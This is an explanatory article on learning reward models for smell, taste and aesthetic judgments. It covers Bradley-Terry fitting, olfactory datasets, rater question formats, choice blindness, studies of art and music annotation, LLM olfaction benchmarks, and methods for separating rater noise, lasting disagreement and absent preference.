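# Learning reward models for smell, taste and beauty when people disagree and cannot say why

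## What a reward model for smell, taste or beauty has to predict

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output, such as a paragraph, a photograph, a soup or a blend of fragrance chemicals, to predict how people will judge it. Developers use the score in place of a person's judgment because a computer can score millions of candidates in the time a person takes to smell a few. Much of the technique comes from work on language models, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the system trains on the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique's origins further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

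Smell, taste and visual beauty are difficult targets for a reward model. People judge them quickly and often with conviction, but they struggle to give reasons and frequently disagree. Nobody can write the scoring rule by hand or look up the right answer afterwards. Researchers in machine olfaction, the use of computers to detect odors or predict how people will perceive them, have faced both problems from the start.

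### From judgments to a score

Developers usually build and use a reward model in three steps. They collect judgments from raters, who either rate single items or choose between two. They fit a function that reproduces those judgments. Then they optimise against it by training a system, or searching through candidates, to find outputs with high scores. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a 2017 version of this procedure, by Christiano and colleagues, that repeats the steps. In each round, developers collect new comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, refit the reward model and train the system further. As the system improves, its outputs become less like the ones people judged at the start, so the old judgments become a poorer guide.

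A fragrance maker could run the same loop. Technicians mix samples, raters smell them, and a model learns to predict the ratings from the formulas. An algorithm then searches for formulas with high predicted ratings, and people smell samples of the ones it finds. During the search, predicted ratings replace human judgment, so any error in them affects which formulas the algorithm picks.

Where raters give numbers, fitting can be ordinary regression, often towards the panel mean, the average judgment of a group of raters on one item. Choices between two items need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their scores:

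$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If jasmine blend A scores 1.5 and blend B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. A difference of 2 would raise it to 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Fitting estimates the score differences from the raters' choices. If 70 of 100 raters chose A, the difference that best matches their choices is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. With thousands of pairs, a computer adjusts the function until the observed choices are as probable as possible, a procedure that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

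The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons alone can therefore show that A is preferred to B, but not whether both smell bad. An even split is also ambiguous, because it produces a difference of zero whether the raters were indifferent or fell into two camps with strong and opposite tastes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data for text are judgments made under particular instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. A labeler may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. Someone can check the facts in a text, but a rater who calls a perfume lovely has made no factual claim, and the only further evidence is more judgments.

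### Smell, taste and sight

Colour vision is well understood. *On the dimensionality of odor space* explains that a mixture of three primary lights can match any colour a person sees, so three numbers fully describe the sensation, and that colour screens work on this principle. Smell has about 400 types of receptor. *Odors as cognitive constructs* (Doty, 2025) puts the number of receptor cells at 6 to 10 million, each with one type of receptor. Each type responds to more than one odorant (a chemical with a smell), and a single odorant can activate several types, so the brain receives a pattern of activity across many receptors.

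People have searched for primary odors since at least the 1860s, when the perfumer Eugene Rimmel proposed 18 classes. In 1927 the chemists Ernest Crocker and Lloyd Henderson tried to code every smell with four digits, one each for fragrant, acid, burnt and caprylic (goaty); vanillin came out as 7122. John Amoore later proposed seven primaries, most of them matched to the size and shape of molecules. He then studied people who could not smell particular compounds and concluded that there must be far more than seven. Doty, who recounts these attempts, thinks it highly improbable that any general theory will tie odor qualities closely to chemical dimensions. A reward model does not need such a theory, since it only has to predict what raters report, but its builders cannot measure a few primary odors and calculate all the others from them.

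Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) state in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* that no reliable instrument measures odor perception and that trained human panels are the gold standard. According to the Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023), their panelists learned 55 odor descriptors, such as "mint" and "musty", from reference samples, then marked which ones applied to each new chemical and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 5. One panelist rated a previously undescribed chemical 5 for "powdery" and 3 for "sweet".

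An electronic sensor can detect 2-acetyl-1-pyrroline, the molecule behind the smell of baked bread, whereas a person smells something fresh or roasted. France, Peddi and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Position* and argue that the field should prioritise digitised sensor data over inconsistent human labels. That would standardise the description of what reached the nose, but a reward model would still need the human labels because it has to predict them.

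Taste in the strict sense is simpler than smell. The tongue detects sweet, sour, bitter, salty and umami, with about 40 receptors by the Monell Center's count. What people call the taste of food is mostly flavour, which *Can humans smell tastants?* defines as a combination of taste, touch-like sensations in the mouth and smell arriving from inside it. Chewing and swallowing release volatile compounds that travel up the back of the throat to the nose, and food tastes bland when a cold blocks their path. Smell contributes a large share of flavour in many foods, but there is no robust evidence for the popular figure of 75–95%, according to *What Is the Relationship between the Presence of Volatile Organic Compounds*. The share probably varies between foods and is larger for a ripe cheese than for celery. A model of flavour therefore faces most of the difficulties of predicting smell.

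A digital image is already a grid of numbers, so anyone can copy it exactly and show it to thousands of people, more than once if needed. But each person rating a smell needs a physical sample, and their nose soon adapts to it. In visual aesthetics, the judgment of how beautiful or appealing an image is, recording the stimulus is therefore easy, but predicting people's judgments is still hard.

### Description, similarity and liking

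Suppose a perfumer wants a cheaper jasmine scent. She could ask raters whether a candidate smells of jasmine, how closely it matches a reference sample, or whether they like it. A candidate can smell plainly of jasmine without closely matching the sample, and people who dislike jasmine will dislike even a near-perfect copy. Models trained on the answers to these questions learn different things, and only the model trained on liking can be used as a reward without further work.

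A description model predicts how strongly each descriptor applies. To turn its output into a reward, someone must choose a target profile and decide how much each departure from it matters:

$$R_{\text{description}}(x) = -\sum_k w_k\,(d_k(x)-t_k)^2$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the predicted strength of descriptor $k$ in sample $x$, $t_k$ is the desired strength and $w_k$ is the weight. Suppose the target is 4 for jasmine and 0 for fishy. Blend A has jasmine 4 and fishy 1, and blend B has jasmine 2 and fishy 0. With both weights at 1, A scores −1 and B scores −4, so A ranks higher. If the weight on fishy rises to 5, A scores −5 and ranks below B. The descriptor data don't determine that weight, because it depends on what people like, specifically how much they mind a slight fishy smell in a jasmine scent.

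A similarity model predicts the perceived distance between two samples. The corresponding reward is the negative distance to a chosen reference, $R_{\text{similarity}}(x) = -D(x, x_{\text{ref}})$. This suits copying an expensive or scarce ingredient, where everyone already accepts the original. It cannot reward improvements, because a blend that people would prefer to the reference loses points for differing from it, just as a worse one does. Distances also depend on what raters attend to, and Doty notes that people may emphasise different attributes in different sets of odorants.

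Liking ratings can be used without conversion, but they have to be tied to a particular population and setting. How pleasant a smell is depends on its strength and on the rater's past experience, bodily state and expectations. For example, people rate an odor as more unpleasant when told it may be harmful than when told it is safe. A model that receives only a chemical formula has none of this information, so whoever collects the ratings has to hold these factors constant or record them.

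The targets overlap. When researchers ask people only how similar pairs of odors are and then look for the main dimensions behind the answers, pleasantness is usually one of them. In one such analysis, by Susan Schiffman, 50 odorants fell roughly into a pleasant group and an unpleasant one. A description or similarity model should therefore separate pleasant odors from unpleasant ones without being trained on liking scores. That coarse signal is probably least useful where a perfumer needs the most help, which is in choosing among twenty acceptable jasmine blends.

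Most published smell models predict description or similarity. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, list five specialised projects:

| Project | What its models predict |
|---|---|
| First DREAM challenge (an open competition) | intensity, pleasantness and 19 descriptors |
| Second DREAM challenge | perceived distance between mixtures |
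| Principal Odor Map | odor descriptors and similarity |
| Mol-PECO | 118 odor descriptors |
| POMMIX | similarity of mixtures |

Only the first includes anything like liking. *Machine learning for smell* (2025) likewise reports that earlier work applied machine learning to odor similarity and odor character, and *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) also predicts mixture similarity. *NOSE* (2026), a smell model, is an exception because its tests include pleasantness, both for single molecules and for 222 two-part mixtures that 30 expert raters judged. The raters scored simple chemical samples, so the data don't show whether someone would choose to wear a finished perfume.

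### Disagreement, a vast space and mixtures

The Principal Odor Map is a representation of molecules learned by a neural network that predicts odor descriptors from molecular structure. In Modern Descartes' *Machine Learning for Scent Prediction* (2022), a member of the team behind the map recalls a training session where a collaborator passed round very fresh Pennsylvania hay. To him and the other Asian members of the team, it smelled unmistakably of green tea. Lee and colleagues found that individual members of the trained panel also agreed only weakly with the panel mean on "hay", but strongly on "garlic".

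Two measures help distinguish the possible meanings of such a result. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's judgments of the same items match. Test-retest reliability is how closely the same person's or panel's judgments match when they judge the same items again. If the green-tea group reported green tea at every sniff, their test-retest reliability would be high, but their agreement with the hay group would be low. Some differences of this kind have a genetic basis, such as whether coriander smells of soap to someone.

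Averaging makes judgments steadier. Candidates for the panel of Lee and colleagues only had to exceed a test-retest correlation of 0.35 on a pretest (1 would be perfect repetition), yet the mean ratings of the final 15-person panel had a test-retest correlation of 0.80. A stable average can still be specific to one way of collecting ratings. In *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, Huang and Sun (2026) computed the distances between pairs of molecules from two collections of ratings for intensity, pleasantness and familiarity. When they split each collection's raters into random halves, the distances from the two halves correlated at 0.74 in one collection and 0.86 in the other. Between the collections, the correlation was 0.33 for the 63 molecules that both contained. Raters, procedures and methods of averaging all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. A model can therefore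 fit one panel's averages closely and still predict another's poorly.

A reward model for smell also has to cover far more molecules and blends than a panel can rate. Lee and colleagues trained on about 5,000 molecules with known odors and compiled a list of some 500,000 others that probably have one. They estimated that their panel would need about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to rate them all. Predicting a molecule's odor from similar molecules is risky, because small chemical changes can have large effects. *Hierarchies of smell* gives examples in which adding a single methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) leaves an odor unchanged and others in which it removes the odor. There are also too many blends to survey. Ten ingredients can be picked from 5,000 in about $2.7 \times 10^{30}$ ways, even before varying the doses, and a perfume can contain hundreds of ingredients.

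Mixtures are hard to predict because their smells are not the sum of their parts. A Cavendish banana gives off 146 volatile compounds, 31 of which contribute to its odor, but a person smells only banana. Combining separate ratings of the 31 compounds would not reproduce that smell, partly because a molecule that activates one receptor can block another receptor that other molecules in the mixture would have activated.

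## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask them

Raters' answers depend on the form of the question. Someone who cannot name a smell may still pick it out from two others, and a shopper who prefers one jam may give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

### Six kinds of question

In free description, raters smell a sample and say whatever comes to mind. They can report things the researchers never thought to ask about, but they need the vocabulary to do so, they tend to mention smells that are familiar and easy to name, and someone has to interpret their answers. In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people without expertise in smell to describe scents from a set of 20. A program turned each description into a vector using a language model's text encoder, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and guessed the scent whose catalogue entry had the closest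 vector. When one participant described rosemary as a fresh, very green plant that people use in stews or with chicken, the program guessed eucalyptus. Makri and colleagues put the program's success rate at 27.5%. The descriptions may have been better than that figure implies. The catalogue entry for rosemary, for example, named the plant and its essential oil but did not describe the smell.

A fixed word list makes raters' answers directly comparable and their task easier, since they only have to recognise whether a word fits. But they can't report a quality that is missing from the list, and seeing a word they would never have thought of may persuade them that they smell that quality. A blank next to "musty" is ambiguous, because the rater may have looked for mustiness and found none or may not have considered it. Raters can also use the same word for different smells, so some panels, including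 the one with the 55-word list, first learn the words from reference samples.

Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?*, worked with five public smell datasets, which differ in whom the researchers asked as well as in what they asked:

| Dataset | Raters | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodscents and Leffingwell | experts | say which of 138 descriptors apply | 4,983 molecules |
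| Keller | 55 participants | rate 23 descriptors with a slider | 480 molecules |
| Sagar | 3 participants | rate 15 shared descriptors | 160 odorants |
| Snitz | 139 participants | rate similarity | 359 pairs |
| Ravia | 94 participants | rate similarity | 195 pairs |

Numerical ratings are harder for raters to give, because they have to keep a scale in mind and use it the same way all afternoon. People also use scales differently. Suppose one taster gives jam X a 5 and jam Y a 1, while two others each give X a 3 and Y a 4. X has the higher mean, 3.7 to 3.0, although two of the three tasters prefer Y. The mean is a fair summary if the first taster cares more, but misleading if that taster just likes extreme numbers, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

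Reference examples reduce this problem but don't remove it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, showed 15 specialists sample paintings for each level of a 1 to 5 scale, then had them score Chinese paintings. Individual specialists' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. The specialists were split into three groups of five that judged different kinds of painting, so the paintings may account for part of the spread.

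Raters can choose between two samples without using a scale, but they must remember the first while they try the second. This is harder with smells than with two pictures on a screen, and the first sample may dull the nose for the second. Researchers can vary the order so that these effects favour neither sample on average. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of samples, reaching 1,225 for 50 samples. A rater who likes both samples equally must still pick one unless the form includes a "no preference" option.

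Similarity ratings ask how alike two samples are. Raters need no odor words, but they have to decide for themselves which differences matter. Taleb and colleagues tested MoLFormer, a neural network trained on chemical structures without any information about smell. Its measure of similarity correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 in the Snitz data and 0.66 in the Ravia data. When the researchers used it to predict ratings on individual descriptors, the correlations averaged only 0.20 for the Keller data and 0.25 for the Sagar data. The molecules and raters differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the question alone. Similarity may also be easier to predict because a model can score well by separating obviously different smells, such as fruit and fish.

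The triangle test needs the least from raters. They receive three samples, two of them identical, and pick the odd one out. They need no words, scale or preference, only the ability to notice a difference. A guess is right one time in three. If a share $d$ of raters can perceive the difference and the rest guess, the expected share of correct answers is

$$p = d + \frac{1-d}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{3p-1}{2}$$

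Suppose a perfumer replaces an expensive ingredient and 20 of 36 raters find the odd sample. If everyone were guessing, about 12 would be right, and 18 or more would be right less than 5% of the time, so some raters can evidently smell the change. The formula estimates that a third of them can. Stray cues, such as a warmer vial or a darker liquid, inflate the result, and fatigue lowers it. The test can save a developer from collecting preferences between samples that nobody can tell apart, but it cannot show which version people like.

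### Asking people for reasons

A developer might also ask raters to explain each judgment to make the data more useful, but the request may change the judgment itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students judge brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply judged. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which relies on a retelling in Jonah Lehrer's book *How We Decide*, gives the correlation with the experts as 0.55 for students who simply judged five jams and 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons.

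In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may focus on ones that are easy to put into words and choose by them, even if they matter little. People who evaluate many attributes may instead find something good and something bad in everything, so their judgments of the options become more similar.

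Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for a matter of taste, because a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons is not harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. Their paper, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, measured satisfaction instead, which is a better standard for liking. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it weeks later. For a reward model meant to predict enjoyment, this is stronger evidence than the jam result.

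The jam study had only about 25 students in each group, so its exact figures deserve little weight. The broader claim has some support from *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000), which found that giving reasons hurt performance on a task suited to intuition and helped on one suited to analysis.

Describing a taste may also make it harder to remember, depending on the taster. In *The misremembrance of wines past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) compared people who did not drink wine, regular drinkers without training and trained experts. Everyone tasted a red wine, then either described it or did an unrelated verbal task, and finally tried to pick it out from among three others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only among the untrained regular drinkers. Melcher and Schooler argued that these drinkers could taste more than they could describe,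 while the experts had words that fitted what they tasted. In 2014, a joint project by many laboratories confirmed a related effect on memory for faces, though its size depended on timing. That makes the general effect credible, but the project did not test whether it varies with wine expertise.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tested whether people's explanations describe their choices at all. They recruited 180 shoppers at a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden. Each shopper compared two jams and two teas, rated how much they liked each one and chose a favourite from each pair. They then tried what was presented as their favourite again and explained the choice. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, with a different variety in each half. In one of each shopper's two trials, an experimenter secretly turned the jars over, so the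 shopper received the variety they had just rejected.

Shoppers commented on only about 14% of these swaps at the time. Some said afterwards that they had noticed something, and others remarked only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Counting all three responses as detection, shoppers detected 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps. They detected fewer than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with grapefruit, or mango tea with one that smelled of the aniseed drink Pernod.

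Hall and colleagues considered several explanations for why shoppers missed the swaps. Shoppers rated the samples as easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and those who missed a swap found it no harder than those whose jars were not swapped. This suggests that they could taste the difference, but the ratings are self-reports, and a triangle test would have measured the ability directly. Politeness is a less likely explanation, because the experimenters revealed the trick before asking a last time whether anyone had noticed. A personal stake did not make shoppers more alert either. The half who knew they would take their chosen product home detected 19.6% of the tea swaps, compared with 46.3% among the others, and for jam the gift made no difference.

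The basic effect, called choice blindness, has been widely replicated, including in moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. Its interpretation is less settled. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect swaps they do not report.

Choice blindness gives more reason to doubt people's explanations than their choices. Shoppers who justified a jam they had rejected cannot have been describing what caused their choice, but the choice may still have been stable. To find out, the researchers would have had to let the same shoppers choose again without a swap.

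Hall and colleagues go further and argue that a choice does not simply reveal an existing preference. Their argument fits the idea of constructed preference, which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed from experiments on gambling. Many participants chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing seems to draw attention to the odds and pricing to the size of the prize, so people's preferences depend on the question. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people may also come to like a rejected option more after an experimenter passes it off as their choice.

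If people partly construct their preferences, two question formats can produce conflicting answers even when raters are careful. Zhao and colleagues cite research on language models in which ratings and rankings by the same people disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. A fragrance maker therefore has reason to match the question to the customer's situation by asking raters to choose between perfumes, as buyers do, instead of scoring each one for sweetness.

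The participants in these experiments lived in the United States and Sweden, but difficulty with smell words is not universal. Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen verbs for qualities of smell. One describes the stinging smell shared by petrol, smoke and bat droppings. In *Odors are expressible in language, as long as you speak the right language*, Majid and Burenhult (2014) asked ten Jahai speakers and ten English speakers to name 12 smells and a set of colours. The Jahai speakers agreed on names for smells about as well as on names for colours. The English speakers named colours well, but gave long descriptions of smells and rarely agreed on them.

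Some of the difficulty therefore comes from language and habit, and training might reduce it. The samples were small, though, and naming a smell is a different skill from explaining why one likes it. Jahai speakers might be as unreliable as Swedish shoppers at explaining their preferences.

### Ratings against pairwise choice

The painting study allows a direct comparison of scoring and pairwise comparison because the same experts judged the same works both ways. It covered 150 paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. The experts scored the paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of paintings per category on the same five criteria.

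Experts agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert's rank correlation with the consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for pairs and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. The advantage of pairs was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration. This suggests that pairs help most where the criteria are vague, as they are when people judge how much they like something.

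Part of the advantage may come from the study's design. An expert who rates 50 paintings on a five-point scale has to give many of them the same score, whereas hundreds of comparisons can separate them. The experts also rated the paintings before comparing them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have had some effect.

Comparing pairs also took far more time, about 108 expert-hours against 7 for the ratings. At the average pace, one expert's pairs took about seven hours, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.860 on average with the ranking from the full panel's pairs. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a developer with a small budget could reasonably collect more ratings instead of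 fewer pairs.

Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, found the opposite on speed, with comparisons in their survey averaging 10.7 seconds and direct ratings 27.3. Comparisons no longer save time once each painting needs more than two or three of them. Zhao and colleagues collected about 12 pairs per painting, and their experts took a median of 21 to 28 seconds per pair.

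In the survey, one rater matched the other four on the beauty of abstract paintings 75% of the time when comparing pairs and 51% when giving ratings, while another matched them 60% of the time with pairs and 80% with ratings. Bethi and colleagues conclude that neither method is better for everyone. They have little evidence for this, because only five participants gave usable answers and each compared just five pairs of paintings. With so few pairs, changing one answer moves the agreement between two raters by 20 percentage points.

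Ratings also give some indication of whether any of the items is good, which pairs alone cannot do. Zhao and colleagues combined the two by choosing a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and using them as fixed points. They converted each painting's pairwise score $q$ to the five-point scale with

$$s = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

and set $a$ and $b$ so that the fixed points landed near their ratings. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a painting with $q = 0$ would receive 3.0 and one with $q = 1$ would receive 3.9. They tried two ways of calculating scores from the pairs. The results differed by 0.157 points on average with the fixed points and by 0.282 without them. A fragrance maker could do the same by having a panel rate a few reference blends and compare the rest in pairs.

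### One question or several

Someone who asks a music generator for a sad piano piece may receive an excellent dance track. If raters only say which of two clips is better, some will favour the dance track for its quality and others will mark it down for ignoring the request. Their disagreement will look like a difference in taste, even though they answered different questions.

For *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators judged 4,027 pairs of generated clips, choosing the more musical clip and, separately, the one that followed its instructions better. They also gave a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a written reason. With separate judgments, a developer can see whether a low-scoring clip falls short on musicality or on following instructions, and can change the weights later without collecting new judgments. As with odor descriptors, someone still has to decide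 how much each score counts. Ma and colleagues averaged their reward model's two scores when they used it to pick the best of several clips.

When three annotators judged 500 of the pairs again, they matched the original labels about as often for instruction following (75.0%) as for musicality (75.2%), though one might expect more agreement about instructions. Separating the questions made clear what each answer was about, but instruction following remained a matter of judgment. Ma and colleagues did not test a single combined question, so their figures don't show whether the split improved agreement.

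Zhao and colleagues scored paintings on five attributes for a similar reason. They argue that if experts give only an overall score, one may weigh technique heavily and another mood, and the difference in weights looks like a disagreement about quality. But in Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, students who evaluated every attribute of every course discriminated less between courses. Trained experts may be less vulnerable to this, as they were in the wine study. With lay raters, it seems safer to ask for the overall preference first and ask about attributes and reasons afterwards, or to ask other people about them.

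### Trained panels, lay raters and language models

Training helps most when raters have to describe something, because it gives them shared words and practice in applying them. The wine study suggests that experts can describe a taste without losing their memory of it. Training is less clearly useful when raters are asked how much they like something. People who have spent months learning to detect mustiness may mind it more than customers do, so a developer who wants to predict sales should ask people like the buyers, and enough of them to average out their inconsistency. Expert labels can also hide disagreement. The Goodscents and Leffingwell data record only whether a descriptor applies to a molecule, not how many experts would have agreed. Taleb and colleagues caution that a model can also learn the experts' subjective biases from such labels.

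Language models cost far less than a panel and never tire, but everything they have learned about smell comes from text. Makri and colleagues put 1,010 questions to 21 configurations of language models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 64.4% across eight tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the total. Six of the tasks concern what people perceive:

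| Task | Best score of any model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the molecule have a smell? | 92.0% | 50% |
| Choose its main descriptor from four | 80.0% | 25% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 74.9% | 50% |
| Which of two is more pleasant? | 74.9% | 50% |
| Find all the descriptors that apply, from 138 | 42.2% | not comparable |
| Place the similarity of two mixtures in one of four grades | 35.0% | 25% |

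The score for finding descriptors penalises both missed words and wrongly added ones. The pleasantness task is the closest to what a reward model must do, and even the weakest configuration scored 70.3% on it. Greater general ability therefore made little difference, perhaps because human ratings of pleasantness are inconsistent. The task also used only pairs with one molecule rated above the median and one below it, at least 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. A perfumer's choice between two good jasmine blends is harder than that.

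Every configuration scored 2.4 to 18.9 percentage points higher overall when the question gave a compound's common name instead of a text code for its structure. Apparently the models relied partly on what people had written about familiar compounds, which would help little with a new molecule. They also judged mixtures by their shared ingredients. Accuracy on pairs of similar-smelling mixtures was about 85% when the two had many molecules in common, but close to zero when they had few. A fragrance maker using the models to look for a cheap substitute made from different ingredients would run into this error.

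Makri and colleagues translated the descriptor task into 21 languages and found that combining answers from several languages improved the rankings. One DeepSeek model ranked a correct descriptor above an incorrect one 77.8% of the time with the Germanic languages, its best family, and 82.8% of the time with all 21 languages combined. However, the translations started from an English list, so they could not include categories like those in Jahai.

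Models that judge images and music have the advantage of receiving the picture or recording itself, but the form of the question matters for them too. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to score paintings directly, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. When they had it compare pairs and built a ranking from its choices, the correlation rose to 0.638. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.746 with direct scores.

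In music, a model's consistency was poor evidence of its accuracy. Two runs of Qwen3-Omni agreed on musicality 94.4% of the time, but the model agreed with the human annotators only 60.4% of the time. Its labels were still useful as a starting point. Ma and colleagues trained a reward model on 110,000 of them and then on human judgments, and it predicted people's choices with 76.1% accuracy, averaged over musicality and instructions. The same design reached 72.2% with human judgments alone and 71.1% with Qwen3-Omni's labels alone.

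## Telling noise, lasting disagreement and absent preference apart

Raters will give different answers to any of these questions, and counting the answers does not show why. Suppose 100 raters each choose once between jasmine blends A and B, and each blend gets 50 votes. Every rater may have had a passing preference that could easily have gone the other way. Half may firmly prefer A and the other half B. Or nobody may have a preference, and all 100 chose only because the form required it.

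A perfumer should respond differently in each case. If preferences are fleeting, the perfumer should average over more answers. If people split into two groups with lasting preferences, it might be worth making two perfumes. If nobody has a preference, the perfumer can use the cheaper blend.

### What forced choices can show

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases, however many a developer collects. "Anonymous" here means that the data don't show which answers came from the same person. In their model, a rater who compares A with B prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or prefers neither (0). The rater's lean, $m$, is the average score that the same person would produce over many repetitions. Someone who would prefer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has a lean of 0.6. Three quantities then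 describe a population of raters on one pair:

- The average direction, $\mu$, is the mean of the raters' leans.
- Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of the leans across raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- Absent preference, $\alpha$, is the share of reactions that are 0.

The model assumes that a rater who prefers neither blend but has to choose flips a fair coin. Such answers favour A and B equally, so they don't move the average, and the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks A is

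$$P(A) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula, so more answers improve the estimate of $\mu$ but don't determine the other two beyond the limits $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If 70% of raters choose A, $\mu$ is 0.4. Every rater might pick A seven times out of ten, which makes both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ zero. Or 70% might always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, which makes $\tau$ 0.84. Or 40% might always prefer A while the other 60% have no preference, so that half of them pick A by chance. A then looks popular although most raters don't care. The possible ranges of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ narrow as raters approach unanimity. At 95% for A, $\tau$ can be at most 0.19 and $\alpha$ at most 0.10. Forced choices are therefore least informative about close contests, such as those between good candidates.

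### Asking the same rater twice

Repeats by the same rater recover the lasting disagreement. A rater with lean $m$ picks A with probability $(1+m)/2$. If the rater's two answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

$$2\cdot\frac{1+m}{2}\cdot\frac{1-m}{2}=\frac{1-m^2}{2}$$

Averaging this over all raters gives the rate at which people disagree with themselves. Answers from two different raters, drawn at random, differ at a rate that depends only on the average lean:

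$$D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-E[m^2]}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves half the variance of the leans:

$$D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{E[m^2]-\mu^2}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is therefore twice the difference between the rate at which different raters disagree and the rate at which the same rater changes answer. If these rates are 50% and 20%, $\tau$ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.6. If both are 50%, $\tau$ is 0, because a rater's first answer predicts their second no better than it predicts another rater's answer.

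Very different populations can produce a $\tau$ of 0.6. Raters may form two equal camps whose members each choose their favourite about 89% of the time. Or 60% of raters may have firm tastes, evenly divided, while the other 40% answer at random. One repeat per rater cannot distinguish these populations, but several can, because the raters with firm tastes in the second population would never change their answer.

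Self-consistency alone is also a poor sign of personal taste. Suppose every rater would choose A nine times out of ten. Each would change their answer only 18% of the time when asked again, but different raters would also disagree 18% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0. Personal taste is measured by the gap between these two rates, and both have to come from the same pairs and the same question.

Market researchers have long used repeats in this way. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compared two ways to estimate whether people could tell products apart and which they preferred. One used a session of four paired comparisons, and the other a session of two triangle tests and one paired comparison. Preference datasets for language models rarely allow the same calculation. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the PRISM dataset assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the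 same item, and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without the raters' identities. A developer who wants to use the rule has to plan for it before collecting data.

### Adding a "no preference" option

Repeats cannot separate noise from absent preference. A rater who doesn't care flips a new coin on the second occasion and changes answer half the time, as does a rater with a passing preference. The option to report "no preference" separates them, but it cannot distinguish passing preferences from two firm camps. In the model, the three explanations of an even split produce these results:

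| Situation | Forced choices | Same rater changes answer | Raters choosing "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing preferences | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

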